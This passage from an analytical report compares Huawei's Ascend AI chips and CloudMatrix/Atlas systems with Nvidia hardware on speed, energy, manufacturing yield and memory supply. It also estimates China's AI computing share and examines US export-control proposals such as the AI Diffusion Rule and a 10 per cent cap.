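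energy per operation: 3.9 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 2.3 times as much

The text of Patel and colleagues' article gives slightly higher ratios, 4.1 for power and 2.5 for energy per operation.

Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's NVL72, but it has 384 chips rather than 72. A buyer free to choose either could install five NVL72s instead, with 360 chips in total. These would provide 900 petaflops, three times the CloudMatrix's computing power, and draw 725 kilowatts.

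Matching the 16-bit speed of one NVL72 takes about 230 Ascends, or 3.2 for each Nvidia chip, and 2.3 times as much energy. Matching its memory bandwidth takes about 180, or 2.5 for each Nvidia chip, and 1.8 times as much energy. As with the H20, substitution is more efficient for generating text than for training. The 16-bit comparison also understates Nvidia's advantage, because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the 910C cannot go below 8 bits.

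For customers in China, where energy is abundant, the electricity bill is modest. Tom's Hardware reports prices as low as $56 per megawatt-hour in some regions. At that price, a CloudMatrix running at full power all year uses about $270,000 of electricity, roughly $200,000 more than an NVL72.

### Huawei's serving test

Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow tested the system on DeepSeek-R1. This model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They stored the weights as 8-bit integers because the 910C has no circuits for the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek uses. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model scored about the same as DeepSeek's own service.

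The test used 256 of the 384 chips, with separate groups for the two phases of inference. Six groups of 16 chips processed prompts, and one group of 160 generated answers. Those 160 chips have 320 dies, and each die held a single expert. Each layer had 256 different experts, and the remaining dies held copies of the busiest ones and of a shared expert. An operator can assign more chips to processing prompts if prompts are long, or more to generation if answers are long.

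The engineers aimed to produce a token for each user at least every 50 milliseconds, or 20 tokens per second. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each chip served 96 users at once:

96 users ÷ 0.0494 seconds per token ≈ 1,943 tokens per second

The table compares this result with others' published figures for the same model on Nvidia chips. SGLang is an open-source program for serving models.

| Tokens per second per chip | Reading prompts | Generating answers |
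|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's test | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's benchmark | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

The 910C came within about 10 per cent of the H100 in both phases. At that rate, replacing 1,000 H100s would take about 1,100 of the Huawei chips, compared with 1,270 going by the two chips' 16-bit ratings. DeepSeek's benchmark puts the H800 further ahead of the 910C, especially at reading prompts. DeepSeek's live service was slower than its benchmark, as is normal when demand varies. Huawei's controlled test is not directly comparable with the live service.

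The paper emphasises a different measure, tokens per unit of rated arithmetic speed, on which the Ascend beats every Nvidia result at generating answers. This measure favours the Ascend because its arithmetic speed is lower than the H100's, while its memory bandwidth is almost as high. Per unit of memory bandwidth, the Ascend generated about 6 per cent fewer tokens than the H100.

Huawei had an interest in the outcome and chose the settings. The 6,688 tokens per second given in the paper's abstract for reading prompts is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly among the experts. For the generation figure, the model predicted one extra token at each step, and the engineers assumed that 70 per cent of these predictions would be right. The H100 result relies on a similar assumption, so this assumption affects the absolute speeds more than the comparison.

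Each chip produces much less when users need faster answers. To give each user a token every 15 milliseconds, a chip could serve only 8 users at once instead of 96, and its output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second. Nvidia's chips also lose output at faster speeds, but the paper doesn't compare the two companies' chips at this speed.

### Training on Ascend chips

There is less evidence that Ascend chips are good at training. Huawei has used them for its own Pangu models, including Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion weights and uses 39 billion of them for each token. Huawei reported 30 per cent utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Meta reached 41 per cent with Llama 3, but mixture-of-experts models need more communication between chips, so not all of the difference is due to the hardware.

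At 30 per cent utilisation, about 17,000 910Cs, or 45 CloudMatrix systems, would match 10,000 H100s running at Meta's 41 per cent. That is 1.7 Ascends for each H100, instead of the 1.27 calculated from the chips' ratings. A large Chinese company could assemble that many chips. Pangu therefore suggests that Ascends can train large models with a moderate loss of efficiency, at least when the chips' own maker does the work.

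An outside developer had more trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on them and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training, while using Huawei's for inference. Training is easier to disrupt than inference because one failed chip can stop the whole run and a software error in the weight updates can spoil weeks of work. A high rated speed is of little use if a developer can't keep a run going, so the failure doesn't show that Huawei's chips lacked computing power.

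By 2026, there was evidence of more ambitious training. The Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). Post-training covers fine-tuning and other adjustments to a finished model. This run changed all the weights, which is harder than changing only a few. The cluster had the rated speed of about 790 H100s, much less than the clusters developers use to train frontier models from scratch.

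Huawei claims that the CloudMatrix is the only Chinese system of its kind to have trained a state-of-the-art model, according to *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (李, 2026), a news report from an AI conference in Shanghai. The claim is hard to assess without the model's name and details of the training run.

### The Ascend 950 and larger systems

At the same conference, in July 2026, Huawei exhibited the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 1,024 of its newer Ascend 950 chips. The system is rated at 1 exaflop (a million trillion operations per second) in 8-bit floating point, or about 1,000 trillion per chip. The 910C performs about 1,500 trillion with 8-bit integers, according to the ratios in Huawei's serving paper.

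The Ascend 950 is slower on paper than its predecessor, the 910C, although it can use 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers directly. Its TPP is about 8,000, half of the H100's but well above the 4,800 threshold. If a Blackwell chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as is usual, the Ascend 950 has about a fifth of its 8-bit speed, compared with almost a third for the 910C. Huawei relied even more on the number of chips in the Atlas 950, which uses 2.7 times as many as the CloudMatrix for about 1.8 times the 8-bit speed.

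| | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 | Atlas 960E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 8-bit speed, exaflops | about 0.6 (integers) | 1 | 8 |
| 8-bit speed per chip, trillion operations per second | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Status in September 2026 | More than 1,000 systems deployed | In commercial use | Launched, with chips due in 2027 |

The Atlas 950 has 64 chips in each of its 16 cabinets. The chips within a cabinet communicate electrically, and fibre links the cabinets, as 陶 (2026) explains in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. 陶 also writes that Huawei can extend the system to 8,192 chips. But *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, gives 1,024 as the maximum before the Atlas 960E.

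Individual Ascend 950s also differ in quality. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found versions with different numbers of processor cores and different amounts of memory. Only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, so it sells several grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies. This lets Huawei use parts it might otherwise throw away. As a result, the number of Ascend 950s in a fleet is only a rough guide to its computing power, and a job spread over mixed grades could run at the pace of the slowest chips.

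Huawei launched the Atlas 960E in September 2026. Its optical parts sit a few centimetres from the chips, which shortens the electrical connections and saves power. newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a copy of the company's press release, says that 5,500 of the new parts replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about as much power as an entire CloudMatrix 384 uses, which suggests how much power it takes to connect thousands of chips by conventional means. Huawei also says the change doubles the time the system runs without a fault.

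Huawei plans to release the two versions of the Ascend 960 chip in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The CloudMatrix 384 is the system Huawei has delivered in large numbers. If all 1,000 or more deployed systems have their full 384 chips, their combined rated 16-bit speed equals that of at least 300,000 H100s.

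Customers can also rent the newer Ascend 950 chips through Huawei's cloud division, which opened the service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

### DeepSeek's live traffic

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) identifies the chips as the 950DT version. Over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. Half of the users received the first token within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

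That is almost seven times the speed per user of Huawei's main test in 2025, but the model and the workload were different. The quick start also depended on saved data, because DeepSeek's service had already processed most of the input and only had to fetch the results. At the speed in Huawei's test, a group of 16 910Cs would need more than a second to read 98,000 new tokens.

DeepSeek puts its revenue at 118 yuan (about $18) per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. The figure suggests that serving on Ascends can make commercial sense, but it excludes DeepSeek's costs. These figures also don't show how many chips were in use or what share of DeepSeek's users they served. Still, this is stronger evidence than Huawei's 2025 test because a customer reported it from a live service, though DeepSeek is not neutral, since it works closely with Huawei on the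 software.

In September 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was planning a data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Each chip can perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so by that measure the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100s. Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind, but DeepSeek intended to use these chips only to run models, according to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). The article also predicted that Huawei would need more than a year to fill the order.

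Two months later, the plan seemed to have changed. Li reported in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) that DeepSeek now intended to use Ascend 950s as the main hardware for training its next-generation V5 model in 2027. A successful run would be the clearest evidence yet that an outside developer can train a leading model on large numbers of Huawei's weaker chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, and possibly 2027.

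## Whether China can make enough chips to offset their weakness

Huawei's large systems show that many weak chips can work together, but China also has to make enough of them. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would use half of those that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. According to TechNode, the cluster's schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand from Chinese buyers.

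### Logic dies and yield

An AI chip needs logic dies and memory, which come from different factories. China's most advanced maker of logic is SMIC, which produces Huawei's newer dies on a 7-nanometre-class process. TSMC prints the finest patterns on Nvidia's chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The United States has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep EUV machines out of China, according to former White House official Feith's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. SMIC therefore uses older machines and builds up each fine pattern in several exposures, which is slower and more expensive. In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-produced process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

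Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of about 20,000. How many chips a wafer provides depends on the yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 per cent. For larger dies with the same density of defects:

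yield = 0.7^(die area ÷ 137)

A die of 800 square millimetres, about the size of an H100, has a yield of only 12 per cent. Huawei seems to have chosen smaller dies for this reason. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950's are about 400. The table applies the formula to both chips, assuming a wafer holds about 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller ones.

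| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 49 |
| Finished chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| Rated speed of those chips, in H100s | 5.6 | 12.5 |

The 950 is slower than the 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power. The 70 per cent figure is only an illustration, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields and Huawei sells some faulty dies as lower-grade chips. Still, the calculation helps explain Huawei's otherwise odd decision to follow the 910C with a weaker chip.

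At 25 chips per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would yield 6 million Ascend 950s a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.1 million in 2026, which would take less than a fifth of that capacity. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC could make even more, tens of millions of Ascend dies a year, if it made nothing else. SMIC also has to supply other customers and make Huawei's phone chips, but logic die production is probably not the tightest limit at present.

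### The dies from TSMC

Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) reports that Huawei probably used another Chinese company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million dies from Taiwan's TSMC. US controls forbid TSMC to make such chips for Huawei. Epoch AI puts the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die.

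McGuire suspected in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that most or even all Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs contained TSMC dies. Later sales estimates are consistent with that. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that by the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 600,000 910Bs, which have one die each, and 907,000 910Cs, which have two. Those chips contain 2.4 million dies in total, so if Huawei lost a fifth of its dies in packaging, it would have used about 3 million. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies could account for nearly all of them, though this doesn't prove that SMIC made none. The Ascend 950 is a better test of Chinese manufacturing because it depends much more heavily on SMIC.

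### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI thinks the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose stacks sit beside the logic dies. Its leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The Chinese company CXMT is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity, and the smaller XMC makes about a tenth as much in Epoch AI's model.

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US export controls of December 2024 took effect. Each Huawei 910C chip uses eight stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile went to Huawei and that 20% of Huawei's share was lost in packaging, which leaves enough for about a million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

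The table shows where Epoch AI thinks the memory for Huawei's 2026 production will come from. The last column is each number multiplied by the chip's rated speed.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
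| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Only about a seventh of this computing power depends on Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls them speculative.

Huawei is using the 950PR to get around its HBM shortage. The chip probably uses cheaper memory that CXMT already makes in large amounts, and it has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei intends it for prefill, the phase of inference that depends least on bandwidth, and saves its HBM for the 950DT. This works as long as customers have enough prefill work to keep 750,000 chips busy.

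### Weak chips use more of what is scarce

Huawei could make up for a slow chip by building more of them if it had enough parts, but every additional chip needs more of the same parts. In 8-bit operations, about five Ascend 950DTs match one Nvidia B300. The B300 has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, while five 950DTs have ten smaller logic dies and 20 stacks of HBM. At the yield in the example above, SMIC would have to print about 28 dies to get ten good ones. A country with weaker chips also needs more HBM for the same computing power, and China is short of HBM.

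Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that relies solely on Chinese HBM into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times as large. For 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, or about 100 times as much in total. By then, the Chinese memory maker CXMT would be starting 100,000 HBM wafers a month, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, but most of the benefit would be lost because Nvidia's chips will have improved faster than Huawei's.

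Huawei could also put less memory on each chip. It would then need more logic dies for each gigabyte of memory, so the bottleneck could move from CXMT's memory production to SMIC's logic production.

### Comparing the estimates

Analysts use different methods and units to estimate Huawei's output for 2026. The table's H100-equivalents column converts their estimates to a common unit, counting a B300 as 2.5 H100s, as Cottier and Bye do, and an H200 as one.

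| Estimate for 2026 | Published figure | H100-equivalents | Share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | 650,000 | Under 3% of Nvidia | High end of public forecasts, multiplied by speeds in company roadmaps |
| McGuire, generous case | 2 million chips | 1.3 million | 4% of Nvidia | Twice the median case |
| IFP, quoted by Feith | 62,000–160,000 B300s | 155,000–400,000 | 1–2% of US output | Range for Huawei against 6.89 million B300s for the United States |
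| CNAS | 390,000 H200s | 390,000 | Not given | Average of forecasts by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 | Under 4% of Nvidia | Sum of what each source of memory can support |

The highest figure for Huawei is more than eight times the lowest, but all the shares are between 1 and 4 per cent. American production is so large that even a big error in the Huawei figure hardly changes the comparison.

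The forecasts from CNAS's two sources show how much chip production depends on memory supply. SemiAnalysis forecast 300,000 910Cs, assuming that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit production. Bloomberg forecast 600,000, plus 100,000 of a planned successor. Neither forecast includes the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. That chip accounts for about three quarters of the difference between CNAS's estimate and Epoch AI's.

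McGuire meant the generous case to be implausibly high. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate and four times the US Commerce Department's figure, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. On those assumptions, Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. By September 2026, Epoch AI also put Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips. McGuire's upper bound for that year had become the best estimate, so most earlier forecasts were far too low.

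But his conclusion about the share still held. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and even at the edges of its uncertainty range, Huawei's share reaches only 6 per cent. Huawei had announced a faster schedule for its next chips shortly before the report's September update, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) still estimated that Nvidia would produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026.

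McGuire also calculated that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output. No chipmaker could grow that fast. The increase would take Huawei from 800,000 chips to 80 million, and since 4 million would equal 2 per cent of Nvidia's output, 80 million would equal about 40 per cent.

The comparison with Nvidia leaves out other Chinese and American producers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing power, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. In the United States, Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

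### How the unit changes the gap

Huawei can look like a serious competitor or a negligible one, depending on the unit of measurement. These shares come from Epoch AI's figures for 2026, and the 5 to 6 per cent share is calculated from the bandwidth of each type of Ascend chip.

| Unit | All Ascends, as a share of Nvidia's output | Only Ascends with Chinese HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25% | 4% |
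| 8-bit computing power | 4% | 0.5% |
| Memory bandwidth | 5–6% | 1.4% |

The number of chips is the least useful measure, because a Huawei 950PR and an Nvidia Rubin each count as one chip. Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating text, than on computing power, and Epoch AI expects that difference to grow. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would reach 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's bandwidth in 2028, but only about 1 per cent of its computing power.

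Lower-precision arithmetic widens the gap. A B300 is about five times as fast as an Ascend 950 with 8-bit numbers and almost seven times as fast with 4-bit numbers. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips were measured at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. The relevant figure depends on the workload. A developer that trains in 8 bits gains nothing from 4-bit speed, while one that serves a compressed model may use it all the time.

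Huawei's chips compare best on price. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs $40,000 and an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese company that mainly generates text might therefore pay little extra to use Ascends, if it could get them.

All of these figures are based on the chips' rated performance. According to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C delivers about 60 per cent of an H100's performance, compared with the 79 per cent its rating implies. At 60 per cent, replacing 1,000 H100s would take about 1,670 of the 910C chips instead of 1,270.

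### Energy and the Horinger data centre

China has the advantage in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, a report in Singapore's Straits Times, that the country's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the AI gap. According to Tom's Hardware, some Chinese regions charged $56 per megawatt-hour by 2025, well below the national average of $90.70 in 2022.

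In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate how much power the computers at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, could draw. They measured the cooling towers and chillers on the roofs, estimated how much heat these could remove, and calculated the power from that. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because its buildings had too little cooling for AI servers. The remaining four buildings had an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that three of the four were running.

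The estimate of Horinger's chips is based on Huawei's sales at the time each building opened, with four months allowed for installation. It comes to 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Given the uncertainty in the chip estimate, the figure could be between 3 and 12 per cent.

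Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts the power of the working part of the site at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's NVL72 needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Matching Colossus 2's computing power with buildings like Horinger's would take about 2.4 gigawatts and 1.5 million Huawei 910C chips.

China could conceivably supply the power. DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale site in the same region, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* page describes another campus there as part of a 10-gigawatt project. But China could not supply the 1.5 million chips, which is far more than the 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold to all its customers by March 2026. Cheap energy lets China run weaker chips without worrying much about the electricity bill, but it doesn't fix the shortage of chips.

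Epoch AI expects the next building at Horinger to open in early 2028 with about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs, adding 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. It would use about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, some 70 per cent more than the present buildings. Designing the chip for SMIC's yields may have made it easier to manufacture but increased its power consumption.

### Whether one developer can get enough

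*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that a small national supply of chips might still be enough for one very large project. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. Harithas considered this comparison misleading, because he thought the important question was whether China could concentrate enough chips for at least one developer to match the leading American ones. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips, so China had enough many times over. He thought it could also assemble clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips, and perhaps a million.

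His count includes H20s, which Washington soon stopped Nvidia from selling freely, and treats every chip as equal. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact total, because even a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output would equal 88,000 H100s, more than Horinger has now.

Some of China's AI computing power appears to be concentrated at large sites. The VNET campus, which may belong to ByteDance, has Ascend 910Cs equivalent to an estimated 123,000 H100s, and Epoch AI projects that this will rise to 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. At the 30 per cent utilisation that Huawei reported for its Pangu model, the current cluster could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, about 80 times the number used to train Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. A developer with exclusive use of such a site could train a very capable model.

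China would still have far less computing power than the leading American companies. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: the VNET campus and Huawei's campus at Wuhu. Colossus 2 has about nine times the computing power of the VNET campus. Putting Huawei's entire 2026 output into a single cluster would give China almost 80 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power, but ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek would have to share that cluster, and nearly half of its computing power would come from 950PRs, which have slow memory.

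The Chinese government could try to pool the chips without moving them. Harithas points to the National Unified Computing Power Network, a programme launched in 2022 to share computing power across the country. Such a network suits many independent jobs much better than a single training run.

Harithas himself expected concentrating chips to work only for a while, because a leading model might need millions of them by 2030. McGuire estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.2-fold a year. Huawei's output of Ascend chips slightly less than doubles each year. If both trends continued, one frontier training run would need a larger share of China's chips every year, and eventually more than the whole supply.

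In the meantime, reserving chips for one developer's training run would also leave fewer for running models for users, unless China imported chips such as the H200. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the larger American stock of chips would matter more for the economy and for technological leadership. Even an excellent model needs many chips to serve hundreds of millions of people.

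## Limits on a country's total: the AI Diffusion Rule, the 10 per cent proposal and the SCALE Act

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published export quotas that limited the total TPP of the chips going to each country. The Trump administration withdrew them in May. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, then proposed capping China's computing power at a percentage of America's.

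### Quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, were largely exempt. Licence applications for exports to China, Russia, Iran and other embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. Quotas applied to all other countries, including Switzerland and India.

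BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also wanted developers to build the largest AI clusters in places where theft and misuse were unlikely. The table converts BIS's main allowances into H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800.

| Allowance | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
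| One country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country whose government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved data-centre company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, late 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The country figure matches the "roughly 50,000 high-end AI GPUs" in a law firm's summary, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is three times as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3. At Meta's utilisation, 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The same rule restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more operations than that. BIS presumed it would approve licences until a country had used up its quota and would refuse them after that.

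A country's total computing power could exceed its quota, because approved data-centre companies had separate allowances and several of them could operate in the same country. BIS set these allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could get a broader approval. It let them put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power in non-allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. The American companies among them also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

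Small orders apparently didn't count towards a country's quota either. According to the archived regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would add up the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025, and small orders needed no licence. Ten companies that each bought 1,700 H100s a year for three years would have received 51,000, slightly more than their country's whole quota. The small-order allowance applied to each ultimate parent company, so a buyer couldn't get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

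Because the quota was measured in TPP, a buyer could not get more total rated speed by ordering a larger number of weaker restricted chips. A country could have used its quota for 50,000 H100s or about 158,000 A100s, which have the same total rated speed. But the rule counted only chips above the main thresholds of 2023. The H20 falls below them, so a country could have imported any number of them. About 334,000 H20s have the same total TPP as the quota, and far more total memory bandwidth than 50,000 H100s.

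The rule would have required exporters shipping chips in the notification bands to China to tell BIS whether the chips were going into a cluster and, if so, the total TPP of the finished cluster. BIS set no figure at which it would object.

### Objections and withdrawal

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group, attacked the quotas in April 2025. It called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that BIS had written it without accurate data or the industry's expertise (SIA, 2025). BIS had promised that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology, but SIA said it imposed worldwide licensing on mainstream products, including consumer products and older chips, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster.

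As SIA said, the licence requirement took no account of cluster size, but the exemptions did. A buyer could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if it certified its total and the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certification. Another exemption covered gaming cards everywhere except embargoed countries. The quotas would have mainly affected companies and governments planning large data centres.

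BIS began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025), BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement but gave no date for either. As a result, nobody found out whether BIS could enforce the quotas, or how many buyers would have turned to chips that didn't count towards them.

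### A cap at 10 per cent of the US total

Moolenaar proposed his cap in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 25 August 2025, shortly after the US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s again. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published, he wrote that export controls had focused too much on particular chips and too little on total computing power. He wanted to prevent "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips".

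He proposed two limits. The first, which he called the rolling technical threshold, would let American companies sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best China could make in commercial quantities. The second would cap China's total computing power, including that from chips it made itself, at 10 per cent of America's. BIS would consider each licence application's effect on that total, and would set both limits using a yearly assessment by the intelligence agencies.

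The per-chip limit would cover TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, so Nvidia couldn't compensate for slow arithmetic with fast memory, as it did with the H20. Moolenaar wrote that BIS already used all four to control AI chips, but BIS had stopped using interconnect speed in 2023.

He quoted a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips domestically in 2025, while American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips. If those 14 million are the US total and every chip counts equally, the cap is 1.4 million chips. The table shows how many imports the cap would allow as China's own production rises.

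| Chips made in China | Imports allowed | China's total as a share of the US total |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1,200,000 | 10% |
| 800,000 | 600,000 | 10% |
| 1,400,000 | 0 | 10% |
| 2,000,000 | 0 | 14% |

Until domestic production reaches 1.4 million, each additional Chinese chip replaces an American one and the total stays the same. After that, BIS can only refuse licences, and China's total rises with every chip its factories make. The cap is then a ban on exports, even of American chips much weaker than Huawei's. The rolling threshold no longer has any effect, and Chinese companies can't legally import the American hardware that Moolenaar wanted to keep them dependent on.

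The second row matches Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's 2025 production. Chips with dies from TSMC, which Huawei didn't make domestically, may explain part of the gap between that estimate and the Commerce Department's figure. Still, BIS could have allowed 1.2 million imports or half as many, depending on which number it used.

China's stock of chips might already exceed the 10 per cent cap. By Epoch AI's estimates, China has about 14 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States, or about 9 per cent without smuggled chips. Moolenaar defined the total as Chinese production plus "chips sold into China", which leaves it unclear whether smuggled chips count. If they do, BIS might be unable to approve any exports.

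The ratio also depends on the unit. Harithas's projection puts it at 32 per cent, because he counted every chip equally.

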